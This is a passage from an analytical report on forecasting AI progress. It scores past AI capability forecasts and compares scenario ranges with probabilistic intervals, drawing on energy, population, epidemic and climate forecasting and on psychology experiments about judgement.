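In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published trend forecasts that can now be checked. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score, so that the forecast levels off near the maximum score.

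They had compared six methods on 38 older models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier models and testing it on later ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A method that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores had a lower error of 8.2 points, but the scores it needed weren't available for all leading models.

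The next table shows their forecasts for January 2026 alongside the AI Digest survey's medians and the results Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the trend method and the survey made nearly the same forecasts and the same mistakes. The survey was far more accurate on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to the trend method because Pimpale and colleagues had only RE-Bench scores from models that METR had tested without much effort to get the best out of them. They warned that 0.73 might be too low. Such effort matters a great deal, since on SWE-bench Verified the same model scored about 33% with their simple software tools and 62% with the best public ones.

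They gave no intervals for these scores in their written results, but the backtest can be used to estimate them. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 9.5 points, an 80% interval extends about 12 points either side of the forecast. Such an interval would have contained the SWE-bench Verified result but not the Cybench result. Even this interval may be too narrow, because some of the backtest periods lasted only two months, while the real forecast was made almost a year ahead.

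Their published intervals are for dates. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1, the level of a strong human solution, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year before the central date but inside the interval. The interval spanned almost eight years, so there was little risk of the outcome falling outside it. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, they gave a central date of March 2026 and an interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

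These intervals came from refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They show how much the fit depends on which models are in the sample, but they don't account for the method's errors in earlier forecasts or for a new way of training models. Pimpale and colleagues said that almost all their data predated reasoning models, which use more computing power while answering, and that progress might therefore be faster than they forecast.

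### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a time-horizon forecast in Planned Obsolescence with a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval from 15 to about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because recent growth might have been faster. Her interval almost matches the range between the seven-month and four-month projections above, so she in effect gave that range a 60% probability.

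In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also had reasons besides the new estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra added that people can usually split a very long project into shorter pieces. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of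 almost any size, and the measured horizon could rise sharply.

Her new guess was far outside her old interval. A lognormal distribution fitted to her January figures gives about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, which is what she expected seven weeks later. A calibrated forecaster should seldom revise a forecast by that much so soon, because most of the year's news is still to come.

The latest measurement is closer to Cotra's first forecast. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 40-hour horizon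 at 50% success, the result is at the top of Cotra's January interval and well below her March guess.

The table shows scores, in doublings, for several forecasts against 40 hours. For Cotra's January range, the score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the fitted bell curve.

| Forecast | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Cotra's January median, 24 hours | 0.74 |
| Cotra's January range | 0.44 |
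| Cotra's March guess, taken as 100 hours | 1.32 |
| Seven-month trend, 15.8 hours | 1.34 |
| Four-month trend, 38.5 hours | 0.05 |
| Equal chances of the two trends | 0.38 |

Her range scores about 40% better than its median. Giving the two trends equal chances also scores better than forecasting their midpoint, 24.7 hours, which would score 0.70. These scores are provisional, because METR could still report a longer horizon in December. The November update also used a new set of tasks, including much longer ones.

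Cotra has erred in both directions. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. For 2026 she also named ten tasks without a clear trend line, giving five an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by December and five harder ones a 20% chance. In August she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, both of which she had given an 80% chance. Planning a wedding, which she had given a 20% chance, was still far off. Overall, she judged that AI was completing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

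### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model instead produces a distribution by simulating many possible histories. The forecasters choose a range of values for each uncertain input, such as the current doubling time, and each simulation uses a different combination of values. The probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is the share of simulations in which it does. The width of the cone therefore depends on how unsure the forecasters are about the inputs, not on how wrong their earlier forecasts were.

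The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters' medians moved later during 2025. Eli Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding milestone was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. At the end of the year, his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

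The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his shift came from the lower requirement rather than from faster progress.

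Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on this judgement in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding a second trend, the "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time and thought the Automated Coder would require 20. If the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027.

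Brendan Halstead thought the model's distribution was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unforeseen problems. Lifland also moved his forecast later for this reason, but the next surprise pointed to an earlier date.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the group to revise its forecasts again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these estimates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had put the probability of a speed-up that large by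 November at under 4%.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At this milestone, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group, yet gave this milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

The new estimate of acceleration fell outside any 90% interval centred on the old distributions, but this miss is less certain than one on a resolved question because METR's figure is itself an estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true value is at the low end of METR's range, the old distributions would look much better.

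To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Forecasters can update a model this way after a surprising result without adding assumptions, but the February date depends on simulations that were very unlikely under the same model in August.

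### When the trend itself changes

A cone built from past errors is reliable only if progress continues to behave as it did when those errors occurred, but the METR trend sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anyone who fitted a line to the early data and measured the scatter around it would have had a narrow cone around too slow a trend. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found intervals based on such scatter to be too narrow.

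Their method offers some protection because trends also broke in their historical data, which made the recorded errors larger. The rough cone above therefore spans 4 to 69 hours after a year, which includes the 40 hours reported in November even though the cone's centre follows the old seven-month trend. But that interval is too wide for most decisions. Fithian's finding doesn't remove the problem either. Some of the earlier growth may have come from an easy stretch of the scale, but the horizon was already past two hours by August 2025 and kept rising quickly.

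Defenders of trend forecasting can reply that forecasters could have seen the change and included it in their forecasts. METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months. The table of scores shows that a forecaster who gave that trend half the weight in late 2025 would have done well.

But METR based that remark on only six models. After six months, doubling times of four and seven months give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.6, while the 95% interval for a single model can span a factor of more than ten. Forecasters need several models to tell the trends apart, though this is easier than the separate intervals suggest because some errors are common to all the models.

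Forecasters who react quickly to new data also risk overreacting. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from under 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, a doubling time of less than two months. Extending that pace to December would have given several hundred hours. To widen a cone by the right amount, a forecaster must estimate how often such trends change and by how much, but METR's data begin only in 2019.

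## Direct comparisons in energy, population, epidemics and climate

Energy forecasters have a much longer record than METR's. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published long-term projections almost every year since 1982, with scenarios around the main projection. Researchers can therefore score scenario ranges and probability distributions on the same quantities, across many forecasts made several years ahead. No AI forecasting project has yet produced a long series of both. Demographers have also compared the two formats, while epidemiologists and climate scientists have worked on the related problem of how to grade a scenario whose assumptions didn't hold.

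### Scenarios against past errors in US energy forecasts

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* contains a reference case, which assumes that current laws stay in place, and alternative scenarios that each change one or a few assumptions, such as economic growth or the oil price. The EIA gives none of them a probability. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these scenarios or the Outlook's past errors better represented the uncertainty in 18 quantities, including the prices, production and consumption of oil, gas and coal, and total electricity sales.

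Their method has three steps:

1. Measure how far the reference cases missed the outcomes between 1985 and 2002, separately for each lead time.
2. Put a distribution based on those misses around each later reference case.
3. Score the result for the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014 against what happened up to 2015.

The study left out the 2009 Outlook because the EIA had revised its reference case without revising the scenarios. The main comparison covers lead times of two to nine years, counted from the year before publication, which would be 2017 to 2024 for the 2016 edition.

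The paper tests four versions of the distribution. The first uses the raw errors, so if earlier forecasts were usually too high, it shifts the new forecast down. The second moves the errors so that their median falls on the reference case. The third is a bell curve centred on the reference case, with the same standard deviation as the past errors. The fourth is also a bell curve, but its width depends on how much the quantity itself changed over the same number of years in the past.

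To score the scenarios with the CRPS, Kaack and colleagues also had to turn them into distributions. They assigned a probability of one-third each to the highest scenario value, the lowest scenario value and the reference case for each year. They also tried spreading the probability evenly between the highest and lowest values, and using a bell curve whose standard deviation was the distance to the furthest scenario. The bell curve is a lenient way to score the scenarios, because it leaves about a third of the probability for errors larger than that distance.

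Forecasts based on past errors clearly scored better than the scenarios. For each of the 18 quantities, the best of the four versions scored significantly better than the three-point scenarios. The bell curve based on past errors ranked first most often, for nine quantities. Under the generous reading of the scenarios, the best version was still significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest scenarios.

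Kaack and colleagues show the size of the improvement in charts, not numbers, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the reference case's errors follow a bell curve, that the high and low scenarios are equally far from the reference case, and that 13.7% of outcomes fall between them.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| Reference case alone | 0.80 |
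| Reference case, high and low scenarios, one-third each | 0.73 |
| Bell curve of the correct width | 0.56 |

Under these assumptions, adding the scenarios improves the point estimate's score by 9%, and using the correct bell curve improves it by 29%. This fits the finding that the scenarios improved only slightly on the reference case. The real gains would differ, since past errors never match future errors exactly.

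This is the most direct evidence on the report's main question, because almost all of these forecasts have the same centre and differ only in their spread. It favours ranges over point estimates, but most of the benefit came from making the range wide enough.

The EIA could fairly object that it never meant its scenarios to contain a set share of outcomes. Each one changes very few assumptions, so the scenarios stay closer to the reference case than they would if several assumptions changed at once. But the EIA has written that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" through these scenarios, so readers have some reason to treat them as a range. That range also tended to be wider in years when the EIA published more scenarios, and the number of scenarios is a poor guide to how uncertain energy markets were.

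The 18 wins out of 18 are weaker statistical evidence than they seem. Three of the prices appear twice, once in nominal and once in inflation-adjusted dollars. The test had at most 11 Outlooks for each lead time and only five at nine years. Kaack and colleagues also treated the scores as independent, although one surprise, such as the shale gas boom, can cause errors in several consecutive Outlooks.

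### How wide the energy ranges had to be

Kaack and colleagues publish the standard deviation of the errors for each quantity and lead time, using all the Outlooks up to 2016. The table shows some of these standard deviations converted into 80% prediction intervals around a forecast of 100.

| Quantity | Two years ahead | Nine years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price (nominal dollars) | 63 to 158 | 32 to 314 |
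| Electricity sales | 97 to 103 | 91 to 111 |

No simple rule such as "plus or minus 20%" would suit both quantities. The oil price also varies so much that a nine-year forecast of $100 a barrel hardly narrows down the outcome.

Past errors were more useful for setting the width of the next range than its position. Shifting the reference case to correct for past bias made it less accurate for most quantities. For example, the EIA's coal price forecasts were too high for many years, then too low, so correcting for the early errors would have made the later ones worse. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark scores may be tempted to make the same kind of correction by adding their average shortfall to the next forecast.

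The EIA's point estimates, from its reference case, also did worse than an assumption of no change for 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes in trend during the test period. Electricity sales, for instance, had stopped growing.

### Expert ranges for the cost of energy technologies

The EIA's method requires a long series of past forecasts. For technology costs, forecasters can instead use past costs, as Farmer and Lafond did. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared models based on past costs with experts' ranges. They checked forecasts as of earlier years against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some of their models used Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage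 each time total production doubles.

The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the actual cost, but the models' medians were also closer to the actual costs. When Meng and colleagues made new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

But both the expert and the model-based forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments adopted new policies and markets responded. Extrapolating past costs can't predict such a change, and the experts didn't allow for enough of it either. The AI tournaments had a similar problem when language models improved faster than nearly everyone had expected.

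The comparison could include only technologies with a record of costs, so it also leaves out new ones, for which people need experts most. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the climate research centre CMCC, notes that experts are often the only source of information on a new technology.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a newer method from Sievert and colleagues (2024) that gives experts an easier task, rating how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be customised for each project. The method then uses cost records from similar technologies to turn these ratings into a range of future costs. When checked afterwards against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. This is encouraging, but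 wide ranges make a high overlap easier to achieve.

### High and low variants of population growth

Many statistical agencies publish a high and a low variant alongside their best guess of future population, to remind users that the future is uncertain (Keilman, 2020). In a review from the same year, *Uncertainty in Population Forecasts for the Twenty-First Century*, Keilman compared these variants with probabilistic forecasts and concluded that probabilistic forecasts are preferable.

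One reason is that the variants come with no probability that the outcome will fall between them. Another is that the same pair of variants implies different probabilities for different quantities. A high variant usually combines high birth rates with long lives, which makes the total population as large as possible, even though births and lifespans needn't move together.

Suppose the best guess for a country in 2060 is 10 million workers and 5 million pensioners. The high variant adds 20% to both groups, and the low variant subtracts 20% from both. Suppose also that each range is a correct 80% interval for its group and that the two groups vary independently.

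| Quantity | Low variant | High variant | Chance that the outcome falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 8 million | 12 million | 80% |
| Pensioners | 4 million | 6 million | 80% |
| Total | 12 million | 18 million | About 91% |
| Pensioners per worker | 0.5 | 0.5 | Almost zero |

The range for the total is too wide to be an 80% interval, because the two groups would rarely be at the same extreme together. The ratio of pensioners to workers, which a finance minister needs to plan pensions, has no range, because both variants change the numbers of pensioners and workers by the same percentage. This makes the ratio look certain, but a correct 80% interval for it would run from about 0.38 to 0.66.

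Adding up countries or years causes a similar problem. If four equally large countries each have a correct 80% range and their populations vary independently, the range from the sum of their low variants to the sum of their high variants contains the true total about 99% of the time. The high variant also assumes high birth rates every year, although one year of high fertility doesn't guarantee another.

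Probabilistic forecasts avoid these contradictions by simulating many possible futures. The forecaster can calculate any quantity in each simulation, including a ratio or a worldwide total, and read the interval from the results. The United Nations first issued official projections of this kind in July 2014, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015).

Consistent intervals can still be wrong, and only recently have researchers had enough data to check them over decades. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, scored a forecast for Norway against the outcomes from 2003 to 2023. Its distributions for net migration were consistently less accurate than those for births and deaths. At a lead time of 20 years, the distributions for births were more accurate than those for deaths at ages 80 and over, but less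 accurate than those for deaths below 75. Alho and Keilman scored only the probabilistic forecast, so their results don't show how much it would have beaten high and low variants.

Some demographers combine the two formats. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, by Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, starts from policymakers' frequent preference for thinking in scenarios. A conditional forecast gives a full probability distribution for each scenario, such as the distribution of population size if birth rates stay low. Readers can see how the assumption changes the forecast and how much uncertainty remains, but a grader has to decide how to score a forecast whose assumption turns out to be false.

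### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong projections

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths three months to a year ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible virus. Each scenario came with prediction intervals that applied only if its assumptions held.

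Howerton and colleagues first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened. Of the 19 factors they could check, 14 fell between the two levels the scenarios had assumed. A factor that changed over time counted if it was between them for at least half of the projection period. Missing variants were the larger problem. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that none of the scenarios had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

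They then graded the projections using only the weeks before any such variant took over and only the scenarios closest to reality, which left 31% of the original material. In that subset, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, while a typical single model's contained about 40%. The combined projection did better because it averaged the models' probabilities, which preserved their disagreements and so widened its intervals.

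The combined projection beat a "no change" baseline on the weighted interval score by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasts could use much newer data.

Separating the two kinds of error also helps explain particular failures. For the summer of 2021, the scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility for the Delta variant, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. The error therefore came mainly from the models or from factors the scenarios hadn't specified, such as how quickly protection from vaccines would fade. For the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good.

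The separation is imperfect, though. If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios with the most realistic assumptions should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, a less realistic scenario did as well or better, presumably because its errors partly cancelled out.

### Adjusting old climate projections for actual emissions

Climate scientists can go further, because physics links the assumption to the result. A climate projection depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that even a model with perfect physics would have forecast the wrong temperature if it had assumed too much carbon dioxide, as some old models did.

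Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected and actual warming over time. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. They put the second measure in degrees:

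implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. A model with the right physics that assumed too much forcing would project too much warming, but its implied response would still be correct.

Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations on the first measure and 14 on the second. The best-known case is the middle scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which projected 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, so the model's response to a given amount of forcing was only about 21% too strong (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

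The adjustment didn't improve every score. A projection from 1970 had a skill score of 0.91 out of a possible 1 for temperature, but only 0.41 for its implied response. Like several others from that decade, it left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong. These errors offset each other in the temperature projection. Across all the projections, the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so the adjustment mostly changed which projections scored well.

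The ratio of warming to forcing can mislead when a scenario's forcing is very different from what happened, as in Hansen's low scenario, which assumed roughly constant forcing after 2000. Scoring by this ratio lowered that scenario's skill score from 0.66 to 0.28 but raised the middle scenario's from 0.48 to 0.79, although both came from the same model.

### A similar adjustment for computing power

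A grader could try the same approach for AI, with computing power in the place of greenhouse gases. The measure below is a proposal and has no track record:

implied response = doublings of the time horizon ÷ tenfold increases in computing power

Suppose a scenario has computing power growing 100-fold in two years and the METR time horizon doubling six times, which implies three doublings per tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power actually grows 30-fold, or about 1.5 tenfold increases, and the horizon doubles five times. The scenario's forecast for the horizon was one doubling too high. But at three doublings per tenfold increase, the actual growth in computing power would have produced only about 4.4 doublings, so the author underestimated how much each tenfold increase would raise capability.

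A grader should report both the unadjusted and the adjusted results. The unadjusted result measures how far wrong readers would have gone by relying on the scenario, while the adjusted result is more useful for deciding whether to trust the author's reasoning next time. For *AI 2027*, the adjustment would probably account for little of the shortfall in 2025, since computing power grew roughly as assumed.

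The analogy with climate is weak in several ways. No physical law fixes how much capability a tenfold increase in computing power brings, and better training methods can raise capability without more computing power. Improvements in models also lead companies to buy more chips, whereas warming has little immediate effect on emissions. The size of training runs is also difficult to measure, as the grader of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay found when estimating the largest one.

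The COVID-19 approach would be easier to copy, but it could leave too many errors unscored. A grader might stop scoring a scenario once something happens that its assumptions exclude, such as a ban on chip exports or a new way of training models. If the Hypermind contest had treated Minerva as such an event, as Howerton and colleagues treated a new variant, its forecasters' worst error would not have been scored. Before publishing a scenario, authors would need to list the events that would end its scoring, and graders would still need to count how often those events occur.

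### What carries over to AI

The demographers' objection to variants also applies to AI scenarios. LEAP's rapid scenario, for example, combines fast progress in software, research, novels and household robots. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios therefore doesn't show how far robots will lag behind software. This problem is probably smaller for AI than for births and lifespans, because many AI abilities depend on the same advances and tend to improve together.

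The energy result is also a reason to distrust narrow scenario ranges, especially when each scenario changes only one assumption. But it doesn't show that AI scenario ranges are too narrow by a similar amount. Scenarios meant to describe extreme outcomes, like LEAP's "slow" and "rapid", may span a range that is much too wide.

The method that performed best in energy is much harder to apply to AI because it needs a long record of forecast errors. By 2016, Kaack and colleagues had 24 nine-year errors for each quantity, all from one agency's forecasts. METR's time-horizon measurements begin in 2019, so the first nine-year error could come no earlier than 2028, and only if someone made a forecast in 2019. Benchmarks seldom remain useful that long. Scores on MATH neared the maximum in less than four years, so the ceiling would have distorted even the first five-year error.

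Most energy quantities also keep their definitions for decades. Kaack and colleagues did have to drop industrial energy consumption because the EIA had changed its definition, and they converted gas prices from one series to another. Such changes are routine in AI. For example, OSWorld's maintainers and METR have both changed the tasks behind their measures. Computing power, chip prices and company revenue are better candidates for a long record, though none measures capability directly.

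Until such a record exists, the nearest substitute is to use forecast errors from other technologies, as the previous section did for its rough time-horizon cone. Forecasters could also start building their own record. If one group published a central forecast, a set of scenarios and the assumptions behind them every year for ten stable quantities, it would have 30 three-year errors after five years. Because these errors would all come from the same short period of AI progress, they would amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests.

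## Experiments on how scenarios and ranges change judgement

Until a long record of AI forecast errors exists, most ranges and scenarios will depend on someone's judgement. We can't tell from the AI forecasts described so far how the format affects that judgement, because the people who wrote scenarios, answered surveys and fitted trends also differed in their information and opinions. Psychologists can isolate the format's effect by giving similar people different tasks, or by questioning the same people before and after an exercise.

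### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He sorted the experts by thinking style into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes made better short-term and long-term forecasts. Scenario exercises seemed a promising way to make hedgehogs think more like foxes, and consultants were already selling them to businesses as a cure for overconfidence.

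Tetlock had his experts imagine, in increasing detail, ways Canada might break up and possible futures for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

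Foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odder possibilities. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review named after the book, that the effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

To see how the inflation arises, suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up within ten years. She then pictures four separate ways it could happen, such as a lost referendum or a debt crisis, and each seems about 10% likely.

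| Outcome | Before the exercise | After imagining four routes | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks up | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Stays together | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

Psychologists call this division of an event into its possible routes "unpacking". The probabilities of the four routes should add up to the original 20%, unless the expert has learned something new, but she judges each route separately and finds each one easy to picture. When Tetlock's experts saw that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, which would be 20% here. Foxes tended to keep the relative sizes of their new probabilities, which would give about 33%.

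If Canada stays together, this change raises the fox's Brier score from 0.04 to 0.11. If it breaks up, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.44. Canada stayed together, so Tetlock's finding on accuracy depends partly on his choice of events, but probabilities that total 158% are a mistake whatever happens. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* notes that the book's main study contained 82,361 forecasts. The scenario exercises, however, covered only two subjects, and LeCompte calls the evidence that they reduce accuracy limited.

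The conjunction fallacy is a related mistake, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler claim it includes. "Spies steal a leading AI model, governments start a crash programme, and AI automates coding by 2028" can't be more likely than "AI automates coding by 2028", but the longer version can be more convincing because it supplies a cause. Unlike unpacking, which inflates the total probability people give to several routes, the conjunction fallacy inflates the probability they give to a single story.

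A story as detailed as *AI 2027* could have either effect on its readers or authors. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved later while he was working on it, not earlier as we would expect from inflation, but the year of AI news he followed during that time may also have influenced him.

### Giving forecasters optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Tetlock's experts developed their own scenarios, whereas Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested the effect of giving forecasters ready-made ones in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. They gave 68 business students charts of artificial weekly demand data for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for three products and 25 for the other three.

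Some students saw only the charts. Others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. The scenarios for one phone, for example, described good reviews and a dispute with a supplier. Each student forecast the following week's demand, stated the probability that demand would be within 5% of that forecast, and decided how many units to make.

Goodwin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation implied by each student's stated probability and compared it with the true one. They didn't ask for prediction intervals. The table gives the averages and, for comparison, results from commercial forecasting software.

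| Group | Error of point forecast | Implied standard deviation (true value 12.5) | Implied standard deviation (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Software | 10.7 | 13.1 | 27.7 |

The scenarios made the point forecasts about 40% less accurate and had no significant effect on the students' uncertainty. All three groups were far too confident. Their implied standard deviations correspond to a roughly 70% to 80% chance of being within 5% of the next week's demand, but even a perfect forecast of 125 had only a 38% chance for the steadier products and a 20% chance for the volatile ones. The students also barely distinguished between the two kinds of product.

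People who forecast from a chart tend to give too much weight to the last value, and the scenarios made this worse. For each unit by which the latest demand was above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units, and those with scenarios by about 1.5. The right adjustment was zero, because the latest value was unrelated to the next one. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other, so that after a good week the best case seemed to confirm that demand was rising.

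Students who received scenarios also made worse decisions. Expected sales were 665 units without scenarios, 628 with mild ones and 643 with strong ones, out of a possible 696. When the researchers replaced the students' point forecasts with the software's, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the scenarios probably harmed decisions by making the students' forecasts worse. Yet students who had received scenarios rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

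This was a hard test for scenarios because they contained no useful information. Demand varied around 125 whatever they described, so the best response was to ignore them. The experiment shows that scenarios can distract forecasters, but it did not test whether a well-researched scenario would help someone who lacked the facts in it, and it covered forecasts only one week ahead.

Earlier studies, which Goodwin and colleagues review, had mixed results. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios. The forecasters became more confident but no more accurate. A 2013 experiment by Önkal and colleagues also found that scenarios increased confidence, this time among people who stated prediction intervals.

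Seeing one scenario can also change how people judge another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two further experiments, in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best or worst case came true. People who saw both scenarios made more extreme forecasts, even though the second scenario described a different future and should not have affected a forecast that assumed the first. The width of a scenario range may therefore depend on whether the same person assessed both ends together. A wider range isn't necessarily worse, given how few outcomes fell inside the US energy scenarios.

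### How the question changes the width of a range

People's ranges are usually too narrow even without scenarios. Most experiments on this use general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, because researchers already know the answers. People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time.

Asking people for more certainty does little to widen their ranges. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 questions. The first group chose whatever level of precision felt comfortable for a casual conversation, such as a decade or a century for a historical date. The second gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The ranges contained the answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively, and their widths didn't differ significantly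 between groups.

People still gave wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the 95% group. A reader could therefore use the widths to tell which answers were less reliable, but not how often the ranges would contain the truth.

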